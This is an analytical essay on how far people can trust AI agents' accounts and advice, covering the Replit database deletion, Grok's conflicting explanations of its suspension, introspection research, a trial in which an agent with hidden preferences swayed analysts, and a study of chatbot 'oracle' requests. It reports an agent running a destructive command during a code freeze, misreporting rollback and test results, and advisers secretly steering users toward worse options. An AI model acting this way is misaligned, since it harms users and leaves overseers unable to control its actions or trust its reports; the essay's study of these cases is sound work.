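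The forecasting experiments found that users often lose trust in a system after seeing it fail, but here the loss did not last. Lemkin had reasons to return that participants in those experiments lacked. The product had changed, he had learned which tasks to keep away from it, and his company was saving money on staff. He was also speaking at events with Replit, which may have made him more generous in public. This is a single case, but it shows that someone can distrust what an agent tells him about its work while giving it more of that work.

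### Why an agent's account of its own act is unreliable

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that carries out the model's commands. At each step, the program sends the model a transcript of the work so far, including earlier commands and their results, and the model generates what comes next. When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the model received this transcript, or whatever part of it the program had kept. The transcript showed that a query had returned nothing and that a destructive command had followed. The model had to generate a reason connecting the two, much as an outsider reading the same transcript would.

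The model that explained the deletion may not have been the one that ordered it. The Stack reports that Lemkin's agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the published accounts don't indicate which model generated which text.

People who break something in a hurry often say they panicked, so a model trained on human writing is likely to use the word too. It is a fair description of the behaviour if an unexpected result really did lead to a rash command. But it also suggests that an inner state caused the command, which the transcript can't establish.

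The claim about the rollback was wrong for a different reason. Backups were part of the system around the model, and the transcript would not necessarily mention them. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks. Replit's public quick-start guide explained that a rollback also reversed database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the claim by reading the guide or trying the feature.

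If the agent had no information about rollbacks, "mistaken" is a better word than Lemkin's "lied". Misreporting test results, as he says it also did, would be more serious, because the real results may well have been in its transcript.

Lemkin's question also supplied much of the answer, since it already stated that the agent had deleted everything without permission during a freeze, and the agent could respond mostly by agreeing. Natalie Bidnick Andreas, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Communications of the ACM that apparent deception is often the model producing a reply that sounds appropriate to the prompt. The same is true of apparent confessions. Lemkin would have learned more by asking for every command run on the database in the past day, with its output, and comparing the list with the database's own records.

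### Grok's explanations of its suspension

Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, provided an even clearer example the following month. On 11 August 2025, Musk's social network X briefly suspended Grok's account. After X restored it, users asked Grok what had happened.

Its answers depended on who asked, and in which language. Rizwan (2025), in *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?*, collected several of them:

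- A screenshot of the suspension was a fake.
- X had suspended it for stating that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza.
- It had broken X's rules on hateful conduct with replies that people saw as antisemitic.
- In French, it had quoted US statistics on homicide by race.
- In Portuguese, the cause might have been bugs or mass reports from users.

Grok also told a reporter that a July update had loosened its filters, and wrote that "Musk and xAI are censoring me", according to AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025). Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that Grok did not actually know the cause.

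Musk had an interest in playing the episode down, and neither he nor X gave a detailed cause, so one of Grok's explanations could have been right by luck. But they can't all have been right, and a user who saw only one had no way to tell whether it was correct. Many reporters and users still treated the answers as inside information. *Why You Can't Trust a Chatbot to Talk About Itself* cites an NBC headline about Grok's "political explanations" as an example of writing about a chatbot as if it were a person with a consistent point of view.

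In an earlier incident, in July 2025, Grok inserted antisemitic remarks into its answers. xAI investigated and traced the remarks to an update in code that ran before the language model and was independent of it. Even a model that could observe its own workings closely would not have found the cause, because it was in another program.

Grok explained itself somewhat better in May, after it had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. It told users that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, and xAI later blamed an unauthorised modification. If that modification was to the standing instructions that a chatbot receives with every conversation, Grok could have read the instructions but not who wrote them. It was therefore guessing when someone asked who was responsible and it named Musk as the "most likely" culprit.

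### Evidence that models can report on themselves

Models may have some access to their own processing beyond the text of the conversation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as writing in capitals. He then added the pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time in the most favourable setting. It almost never reported an injected thought when he had added nothing.

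The model raised so few false alarms that its report of an injected thought was good evidence that there was one. But it missed about four in five injected thoughts, so when it reported nothing, that was little evidence that none was present.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to Lemkin's situation. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When he had also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier internal activity, it more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. This suggests that the model checked something about its earlier processing as well as the transcript. It also means that the model claimed as its own an intention that Lindsey had planted.

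Training may make such reports more useful. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes training known habits into many copies of a model, then training a single add-on that makes the copies report their habits. The add-on also made models report habits that other researchers had installed by different methods, including some the models had learned to hide.

This type of report could help an investigator decide what to test. If a model reports that it tends to rebuild a database when a query comes back empty, engineers can run a hundred queries that return nothing and count how often it does so. They can't test a claim that it panicked on one particular evening this way. Better introspection also wouldn't have helped with the rollback, because whether a backup exists is a fact about the company's servers.

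### Whether an apology restores trust

The agent apologised to Lemkin, writing that it had "violated your explicit trust and instructions". There is little sign that this persuaded him. He said that an apology email the agent had written earlier contained lies or half-truths. But he responded to Masad's list of changes to the product with "Mega improvements - love it!"

Experiments also suggest that words only partly repair trust after a mistake. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had people work with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these responses fully restored people's view of its trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials worked worst.

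The apology that best restores trust may depend on how human the system seems. Kim and Song (2021), in *How Should Intelligent Agents Apologize to Restore Trust?*, studied people who had received poor investment advice from an automated agent. Trust recovered more when a humanlike agent took the blame and when a machinelike agent blamed something external. The researchers scripted both apologies, so the difference did not depend on which one was true.

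An agent's apology is a poor guide to how much to trust it. A person who apologises sincerely will usually remember the mistake and try not to repeat it, but an agent may start its next session with no record of the conversation unless someone has saved a rule for it to read. By Lemkin's account, Replit's agent broke a freeze again two days after he posted its apology for breaking one.

People can also mistake a chatbot's apology for one from the company. *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* describes how Grok posted both a "heartfelt apology" and a dismissive "deal with it" reply within 24 hours. Some news reports presented the apology as genuine regret and suggested that Grok was fixing the problem, although xAI had not confirmed a fix.

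### A confession and an incident review

Engineers investigating a deleted database would normally start with the logs, which record each command, when it ran, which account ran it and what the database returned. The logs don't depend on what the model later writes. For Lemkin's database, they could have shown how many records disappeared, whether a query came back empty before the deletion, and whether the freeze was in force at the time.

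A review would also examine why the command could succeed. According to SaaStr's account, development and live data shared a single database, and the agent had direct access to it. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, so nothing stopped the agent from breaking it. An explanation that covers only the agent's panic makes the incident look like one worker's lapse and draws attention away from the people who designed the system that way. Lima and colleagues feared that explanations from AI systems would shift blame away from designers in this way, but their later experiment did not find this effect.

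Replit's fixes changed the system's design. It separated the development and production databases, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that developers had to move changes into production by hand. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation. In September 2025, it released a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan work before a user lets it build anything (Replit, 2025). SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze, since the agent could still make changes once the user left planning mode.

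Logs also have limits, since they record that a model issued a command but not what in the model led to it. A reasoning trace may help if the company keeps one, but it can leave out what influenced an answer. Investigators can learn more by rerunning the episode on a copy of the system. Suppose they replay Lemkin's transcript 100 times with the empty query result and 100 times with a normal one, and the agent deletes the database 30 times in the first set and once in the second. That would be good evidence that the empty result contributed to the deletion, whether or not the agent mentioned it.

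Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", but SaaStr's later write-ups cite no findings from one. The best-known explanation of the deletion is still the one the agent generated when Lemkin asked.

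## Analysts and a coding agent with randomly assigned preferences

Lemkin could have tested the claim that a rollback was impossible by trying one. Many questions in skilled work can't be tested this way because more than one answer is defensible. In October 2026, Anthropic published a trial in which a coding agent argued for one option on each of several such questions. Professional analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, although a coin flip had decided which one it argued for.

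Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that an agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Under that assumption, the agent is a tool, or at most a collaborator. The trial mainly measured reliance, but it also gives some evidence about roles because it recorded how the analysts took part in each decision and whose work they felt the result was.

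### The farming cooperative

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report the trial in full in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields and wrote a report with an estimate and a policy recommendation.

The cooperative offers its members an advisory service, and about 40% of them have signed up. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial, the board will extend the service if it raises productivity by roughly 3% to 4% and close it otherwise. Farms chose whether to join, and those that did may have been better run to begin with, so the analyst can't just compare members who joined with members who didn't.

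In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to make four decisions about the analysis and then decide what to recommend.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how much enrolled and other farms changed over time ("difference-in-differences") | Compare their levels, adjusting for other differences between them |
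| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| How to weight farms | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more |
| What to recommend | Roll out the service | Discontinue it |

For each participant, a separate coin flip set the agent's preference on each row. The researchers put these preferences in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions hidden from the user. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the same prompt told the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

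### Yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost

The board had not defined productivity. Suppose the average enrolled farm used to harvest 5 tonnes per hectare at a cost of $1,000. On the advisers' recommendation, it now uses more fertiliser and harvests 5.3 tonnes at a cost of $1,050. The other farms have not changed.

Yield per hectare has risen by 6%, well above the board's threshold. Calculated from the same harvest and accounts, yield per $1,000 spent has risen from 5 tonnes to about 5.05, or 1%, which is well below the threshold.

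An honest agent could make a good case for either measure, and an analyst who heard only one case would hear nothing untrue. Yield per hectare is useful because land is hard to add to, and the measure doesn't change just because fertiliser gets more expensive. Yield per unit of cost accounts for what members spend to get the larger harvest, which matters because the board is deciding how to use their money.

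According to 新智元, each of the other decisions could also move the estimated gain by several percentage points, so these choices could determine whether the service passed.

### How far the analysts followed it

The trial had four registered measures of the agent's influence, which the researchers had committed to in a public analysis plan. Each compares what participants did when the agent favoured one option and when it favoured the other, or when it agreed with them and when it didn't.

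| What the agent's preference affected | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Switching after having taken a side | +53 points | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |

The 72-point difference and the 86% agreement describe the same result. About 86% of participants chose a given option when the agent favoured it, compared with about 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 points. If no participant chose an option because the agent opposed it, the agent's preference determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, participants would have made the same choice whatever the agent favoured, and the randomly assigned preference matched that choice about half the time.

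Fifty people made four decisions each, for a total of 200. If these decisions were independent, the margin of error on the 86% would be about five points either way. One person's decisions probably resemble each other, so the real margin is wider, but not nearly wide enough to include the 50% expected by chance.

Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, and very rarely when it agreed. However, Cornelißen reports that in 77% of decisions the agent gave its view before the participant took any position. The 60% figure is therefore probably based on a few dozen decisions, and is weak evidence of how analysts who start with a firm view would behave.

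The direct effect on the recommendation was much smaller and not statistically significant. The data are compatible with no effect and with one twice as large as the estimate. The researchers warn that this is not reassuring, because in an exploratory analysis the four analytical preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

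This makes sense because an analyst with an estimate of 6% and a threshold of 4% has little left to decide. The analysts seem to have followed their own estimates, since the agent's preference had no clear effect on whether their recommendations contradicted those estimates. But the agent's randomly assigned preference had a large effect on the estimates themselves.

According to another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), none of research experience, self-rated skill, education or trust in AI consistently reduced the agent's influence. With only 50 people, the trial could have missed a modest protective effect. Still, the result for trust agrees with Ikeda's finding about ChatGPT's advice.

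### The reasons the analysts gave

Afterwards, participants explained their choices. Herdagdelen and colleagues found that 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The trial in effect applies Cheah and colleagues' inserted-word test of faithfulness to people instead of a model. The agent's preference changed most of the decisions, but most of the explanations left it out. By that standard, the analysts' explanations of their own work were plausible but not very faithful.

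The 15% figure shows that written justifications are a poor record of an agent's influence, but it is weaker evidence about whether the analysts noticed that influence. An analyst asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally give the case for that measure, even if she remembers that a colleague suggested it. Participants did recall most of their decisions accurately.

The question about ownership comes closer to what the analysts believed, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. With a sample this small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 65%, so "about half" is a fairer summary than "most". Some of those who claimed ownership may have been right, because a person who thinks an argument over and accepts it has made the conclusion their own. Cornelißen reports that nobody suspected the agent's view had been fixed in advance, and that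 those who always followed it were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

Professionals were poor at reporting such influences long before they had AI agents. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet the listed price swayed their valuations as much as it swayed undergraduates'. The students admitted this, but the professionals largely denied it and credited the neighbourhood, the property's features and their own judgement.

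### Persuasion, deference or a sensible shortcut

The agent stated its view openly and gave reasons that participants could read and reject. The economist Alex Imas, quoted by 新智元, compared the result to subliminal manipulation, which seems wrong as a description of what the agent did. The researchers attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other.

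The analysts' switching and the echoes of the agent's arguments in their answers suggest that its reasons persuaded them. But analysts who simply went along with the agent might also have repeated its arguments when asked for a justification. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like deference and is close to how someone treats an oracle.

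Herdagdelen and colleagues could have helped to separate these explanations by including a third group of participants who saw the agent's preference with no argument. In the footbridge experiment, Krügel and colleagues found that a verdict without reasons influenced people as much as one with reasons. If the same were true here, the quality of the agent's argument would matter less than the fact that it stated a preference.

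The analysts' decision to follow the agent can also be defended. They were short of time, and both options were reasonable on these four decisions, so the agent's choice was as good as the alternative. This wasn't overreliance in the usual sense, because there was no wrong output to accept.

This defence is unconvincing because the estimates were so close to the board's threshold that the choices affected the result. Letting the agent pick a measure was a reasonable way to save time, but it was less reasonable to give the board a recommendation without checking whether the other measure would reverse it, especially when the agent could rerun the analysis. The board had more at stake in the choice than the analyst did, and it would have read a confidently worded report with no way of knowing that "productivity" could have been measured differently.

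Analysts without an agent also pick methods out of habit or because a supervisor likes them. Those preferences can be just as arbitrary as the agent's, but they differ from one analyst to the next. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent with no assigned preferences, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs, according to Cornelißen. If 20 analysts using that agent followed it as often as the participants did, about 17 would measure productivity the same way. A board that commissioned several reports might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. According to IT之家, the researchers worry about this kind of "false consensus".

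### Fewer errors with the agent

The trial also suggests that the analysts had good reason to use the agent. Eleven other analysts did the task without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent.

That is about six of eleven people, compared with three of fifty. By 新智元's account, those eleven chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the rest in skill or working style. This makes the comparison weaker evidence than the coin flips. If it is even roughly right, an analyst who gave up the agent to protect her independence might make more mistakes.

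Several limits apply to the main result:

- The agent had instructions to favour a side. An ordinary agent might present its preferences less insistently, though the 91% shows that it has them.
- There was one task, with synthetic data. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and might have held out for longer in a field they knew well.
- "Experts" is a generous word for some of them. All passed a test on causal inference, but nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis.
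- The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing, after seeing the data, whichever analysis looks best.

The late registration matters little for the 72-point effect, which is too big to have come from a convenient choice of analysis. It would matter more for borderline results, but those here were non-significant and the researchers reported them as such. Anthropic was also studying its own product, though its commercial interest probably ran against the headline finding and in favour of the comparison on errors and speed.

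### When one of the answers is wrong

Expertise appears to help more in work where the agent's choice can be plainly mistaken. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists think aloud while doing part of a hiring test for data scientists. The participants had 30 minutes to use a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

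The data did not record who had left, and the instructions said so. Without further direction, the agent would make up a substitute. It might label people as leavers if they worked long hours and attended few meetings, then train a model to predict that label from hours and meetings. Such a model scores above 90% accuracy because it reproduces the agent's own rule, so the score is not evidence that it can predict who leaves. Of the 15 participants who handed in a trained model, 11 had made this mistake.

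Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to hand in an invalid solution. The experts tended to break the problem into parts and question the agent's assumptions, but they finished less. Trust in AI was associated with feeling more confident, more satisfied and less burdened, but not with better work. Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses for larger studies, which is appropriate for a sample of 20.

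This doesn't contradict the finding that experience gave the Greenfields analysts no reliable protection. An expert can find an error in the attrition model but will accept the choice of yield per hectare, because it is a good measure. As Cornelißen observes, a review that looks only for errors will miss this kind of influence.

Ma and colleagues also found that people's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. This is a reason for caution about studies that ask people to choose an AI's role in advance. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, for example, participants chose which of three advisers they would consult, let draft a message or let act for them. The Greenfields analysts also had a nominal role, because the researchers had made each of them "lead analyst".

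Records of real use may also understate an agent's influence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses a model to list the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of those about how to do it, a split that resembles a person directing a tool. If the agent argues for yield per hectare and the user types "fine, use that", however, the transcript may show a decision by the user. The trial shows how much influence such a count could miss.

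In those sessions, the agent did more work per instruction for users it rated as more expert, taking about 12 actions compared with 5 for novices. The experts in the think-aloud study controlled the work more closely. These findings can both be true, because a user who gives precise instructions can have an agent do a lot of work and still make the decisions.

### Reasons from an AI teammate

The trial didn't vary whether the agent explained itself. Research on human-AI teams has, but it has mostly measured trust. In *I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain* (2024), Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues ran an online experiment with 156 people about teammates who did something questionable. Explanations increased trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed a human's order, but reduced trust in one that had lied.

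The contrast may come from what people learn from each explanation. A teammate that ignored an order might have had a good reason, which its explanation provides. But explaining a lie confirms that the teammate will deceive people when it sees grounds to, and they are left wondering about everything else it has told them. Losing trust in that case could be appropriate.

In *Understanding the Influence of AI Autonomy on AI Explainability Levels in Human-AI Teams*, Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2024) unexpectedly found that participants rated the AI teammate that explained less as more trustworthy and more competent. In later design sessions, how much explanation people wanted depended on what the team needed to know at the time. A colleague who justifies every routine step can be tiring and may seem unsure. But a preference for a quieter teammate doesn't show that the team makes better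 decisions with one, and the Greenfields analysts might have welcomed more explanation if it had covered the option the agent didn't favour.

### Making the choice visible

Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. They also suggest that decision points be marked as they come up, and that organisations decide in advance which decisions need a person's independent judgement and allow time for it. People have normally taken a signature on a report as evidence of such judgement, but it is now weaker evidence.

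Asking for the user's view first may not be enough, since participants in the trial who had taken a side gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Displayed reasoning also swayed hiring managers who had already made their own decisions, though much less. Presenting arguments for both sides addresses the problem more directly, but evidence that this improves judgement is still limited. Nobody has yet tested any of these remedies on the Greenfields task.

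Turner offers more practical advice. He suggests telling the agent, in its file of standing instructions, to make such choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before putting his name to an analysis, he wants to know how the conclusion would change under the alternatives. For Greenfields, four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses, which an agent could run in one go. The analyst could then tell the board that the service raises yield per hectare by 6% and yield per unit of cost by 1%, and ask which it cares about. This works whichever side the agent favours, and the board makes the choice it should have made at the start.

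### Advisers with a hidden aim

All of this assumes an honest agent and two acceptable options. Sabour, Liu and colleagues removed both conditions in an experiment published in *PNAS* in September 2026 and summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). The 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. The researchers gave each decision four options and designed one to be the best.

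Participants rated the options before and after talking with an AI adviser. One group had a neutral adviser. A second group's adviser had hidden instructions that awarded it 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for another inferior option and none for the best. A third group's adviser had the same aim and a set of established influence tactics.

The advisers with a hidden aim raised people's odds of preferring an inferior option by about five to eight times. If one person in five would otherwise have preferred it, a fivefold increase in the odds would raise that share to more than half. The shifts reached 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Adding the manipulation tactics did not reliably increase the effect, so an adviser apparently doesn't need them to steer people toward worse choices. But these were stated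 preferences about hypothetical decisions, and people may be harder to sway when they are about to pay.

Most participants still called the advisers helpful.

| | Neutral adviser | The two advisers with a hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | 97.5% | 86.8% and 78.9% |
| Emotional decisions | 87.2% | 86.5% and 75.6% |

In the financial decisions, people were only slightly more likely to rate a neutral adviser "helpful" than one working against them, so the rating is weak evidence of good advice. Complaints are more informative. Only 2.5% of people with the neutral adviser did not rate it "helpful", compared with 13% to 21% of those with a hidden-aim adviser, and some participants said without prompting that they suspected an ulterior motive. A company might notice such an adviser sooner by reading its few bad reviews than by tracking the average score. Even reading the bad reviews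 could fail for emotional advice, because people rated one of the two hidden-aim advisers almost exactly as they rated the neutral one.

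## People who ask chatbots to judge and decide for them

In the Greenfields trial, the agent usually gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. Many people ask a chatbot for a verdict outright, on questions such as whether to quit a job or whether a friend is angry with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 45% of the 121 participants said they asked chatbots for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, and 12% said they never did. Most participants were frequent chatbot users, so the general public probably asks for such advice less often.

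In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how people phrase questions that ask a chatbot to judge or decide for them. Phrasing is more direct evidence of the role people give a system than a count of the answers they accept. The team's later revision of the September 2026 paper is more cautious on several points.

### Four kinds of request

Cheng and colleagues sort personal questions by what the user wants to do. For each type, they define an "oracle" role, in which the chatbot settles the question, and a counterpart role, in which it gives users material to settle it themselves. The examples are adapted from theirs.

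| The user wants to | Oracle role | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Understand themselves or someone else | Interpreter: "Does this text mean she's upset?" | Contextualizer: "What are some ways to read this text?" |
| Judge whether something is right | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticise me?" | Deliberator: "What might make a manager's criticism fair or unfair?" |
| Choose what to do | Decision-maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: "What are some ways to set fitness goals?" |
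| Write to someone | Ghost-writer: "Write a text saying I can't make it." | Editor: "Make my draft warmer but still firm." |

The study's oracle roles cover more than cases where the user accepts the chatbot's verdict. Someone who asks whether a text sounds upset may well disagree with the answer. Someone who asks the chatbot to write a text saying she can't make it has already decided not to go, and can read the text before sending it, so she is using the chatbot more like a tool. "Oracle request" is therefore a better name than "oracle use" for what the study counts.

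### How a program labelled the prompts

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, gave each prompt one of the eight roles or the label "not applicable". That label covers factual questions, coding, fiction and messages in which people only describe their feelings.

To check the model's labels, two expert annotators separately labelled 219 prompts. The model agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67 between the model and one annotator, 0.71 between the model and the other, and 0.67 between the two annotators.

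The interpreter label was much less reliable. Of 30 prompts that the model labelled this way, one annotator agreed on 9 and the other on 14. When they disagreed, they often chose another oracle role or thought that no role applied. Each annotator agreed with the model on 94 of the 120 prompts (78%) it labelled as oracle requests of any kind, so the totals are more trustworthy than the figures for interpretation.

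### Three sets of conversations

The first dataset, WildChat, is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the study used those from February 2023 to May 2024. The researchers selected 60,376 English prompts that seemed to contain something personal, and 18% of these fitted one of the eight roles. Within that 18%, the overall share of oracle requests did not change significantly, but requests to interpret or evaluate something became more common and requests for a range of options became less common. Across all the selected prompts, only the rise in interpretation remained significant, and annotators disagreed about that label more than any other.

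The second, ThoughtTrace, contains 8,526 prompts that 1,058 people wrote in 2026. Men made oracle requests more often than women did, and people aged 34 or younger made them more often than older people did. The rate did not differ significantly by education. The data come from a single period, so they can't show a trend.

In both collections, more than 90% of questions about understanding people or judging conduct were oracle requests, compared with about 45% of questions about what to do. This may reflect how people ordinarily ask questions more than anything about AI, since people who want to know whether a friend is upset rarely ask anyone for a list of possible interpretations.

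The third dataset is more informative because it follows the same people over time. Cheng and colleagues built a website where people could upload their ChatGPT or Claude history and see an analysis of it. To qualify, people had to use chatbots regularly, ask them personal questions and have more than 50 past conversations. Of the 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified and 52 completed the study. Those 52 donated 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026, including 30,645 personal questions that fitted one of the roles.

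The raw trend in these messages is steep but hard to interpret, because the first three months contain 82 messages from three people and the last three contain 23,714 from all 52 donors. Comparing each donor only with their own earlier messages is better. On that comparison, the odds that a personal question was an oracle request rose about 40% a year. A donor who began by asking for a verdict in half of their personal questions would do so in 58% of them after one year and 66% after two.

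The donors increasingly phrased personal questions as requests for a verdict, but these oracle requests stayed roughly flat as a share of all prompts. The number of oracle requests still grew because the donors used chatbots more overall.

The flat share partly reflects a decline in ghost-writing. With the two writing roles excluded, the odds of an oracle request rose about 30% a year among all prompts and 58% a year among personal questions. These may be the better figures, because ghost-writing is the least oracle-like of the four roles.

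The data don't clearly show people handing over more decisions to chatbots. In messages about work and relationships, the two largest areas, the odds that someone asked for an evaluation nearly doubled each year from September 2024, but requests to make a decision did not change significantly. The paper's first version highlighted a rise in decision requests, based on the raw trend.

The first version also concluded that people in general were increasingly turning to language models as oracles, while the revised version limits this conclusion to the people in the donation study. The narrower conclusion is sensible because the study had 52 volunteers who already used chatbots for personal matters. The records also can't show why their questions changed. The models improved over the same years, and people may ask for more verdicts because they have found the answers useful.

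### What the donors thought of their own use

Before seeing the analysis, the donors ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most common role. As a group, they ranked asking AI to make a decision fourth, but it was the most common role in their messages. The deliberator role, which they ranked second, was the second least common.

The survey's wording may explain some of this gap. It described the deliberator role as helping the user get more information to make a judgment. A donor who had looked up notice periods before resigning could honestly have chosen that description, but the model would probably have labelled the question as factual and left it out.

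Nearly all the donors thought the analysis was accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One felt "a little gross" about having asked the AI what to do so often. Another wrote, "I get decision overwhelm and want something else to take care of that". But when asked about their AI use overall, 25 thought it was about right, 23 wanted to use AI less and 4 wanted to use it more. Nineteen said they intended to rely on it less as an oracle. The paper concludes that people want to cut down once they know about their oracle use, but only a sizeable minority of the donors did.

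The researchers tried not to suggest that either kind of use was bad, but the website called them "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of a high score for the first.

The donors mostly had practical reasons for asking AI about personal matters. Of them, 81% said they did so partly because it was available when they needed it, and 65% partly because it was faster or easier than asking a person. More than half said it felt less judgmental. People can have all these reasons without regarding the chatbot as an authority.

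### What leads people to ask for a verdict

Two experiments give better evidence about causes, because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random. In the first, 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to accept a job offer or contact someone they had lost touch with. About half knew they were talking to an AI. The others talked to an AI playing a human, and the researchers told them it was another participant.

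| | Told it was an AI | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that were oracle requests | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| People who made at least one | 65.4% | 51.2% |

The experiment shows that the conditions caused a difference, but not which part of them did. An AI playing a human writes differently from one answering as itself, so people may have responded to its style as well as to what they believed it was. A general difference in trust probably doesn't explain the result, since people rated the two partners about equally trustworthy. Half of those told their partner was human also asked for a verdict, so asking for one is evidently ordinary behaviour.

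Participants in the AI condition also gave a metaphor for AI before the conversation. Those who chose warmer metaphors, which portrayed AI as caring or friendly, were more likely to make an oracle request. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not change how anyone saw AI.

The second experiment was a three-week trial that some of the same researchers had run to study sycophancy. Its 1,015 participants talked regularly with a sycophantic model that affirmed them, a challenging one that contradicted them or a balanced one. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic model, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one.

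Random assignment makes this good evidence that a model's behaviour affects how people phrase their questions. The effect is small, about one extra request per hundred messages, and flattery can't fully explain it, since contradiction had the same effect. Cheng and colleagues point out that both models were biased towards taking a side. Users may also have been reacting to particular replies. For example, someone whom a chatbot has just criticised might write "So was I being unreasonable?", which counts as an oracle request.

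The first version put more emphasis on the changes over the three weeks. Oracle requests rose significantly with the sycophantic model but not with the balanced one. That doesn't establish a difference, because one of two similar trends can be significant while the other is not. The revised paper reports a direct comparison, which found no sign that the trends differed (p = 0.99). The first version also asserted that verdicts from a model lead people to ask for more of them, which the revised paper treats as a hypothesis.

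### Answers without a verdict

Cheng and colleagues also tried to make models' answers less oracular, meaning that they leave the judgment to the user. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, advising them to do one is oracular, even with supporting evidence. A non-oracular answer could give facts about PhD programmes or ask questions that help the person reflect.

Under this definition, "Do the PhD" gets the same label alone as with four good reasons, so the study can't show whether reasons make people more deferential. In the footbridge experiment, a verdict influenced people about as much without reasons as with them. Cheng and colleagues focus on whether the chatbot gives a verdict at all.

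The simplest method was to add a description of the user's goal to the prompt. Models gave fewer verdicts when told that the user wanted to work the matter out alone, and more when told that the user wanted a fast answer. In another version, the model first chose the goal itself. Three commercial models chose a fast answer about half the time, while four small open models did so in at most 8% of cases. Asking models to think more generally about the user's long-term goals did not significantly reduce verdicts.

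The second method was to train the four open models further on pairs of answers to the same question, so that they favoured the one without a verdict. This worked about as well as describing the user's goal, but the models that cut verdicts the most also lost the most on an automatic measure of answer quality.

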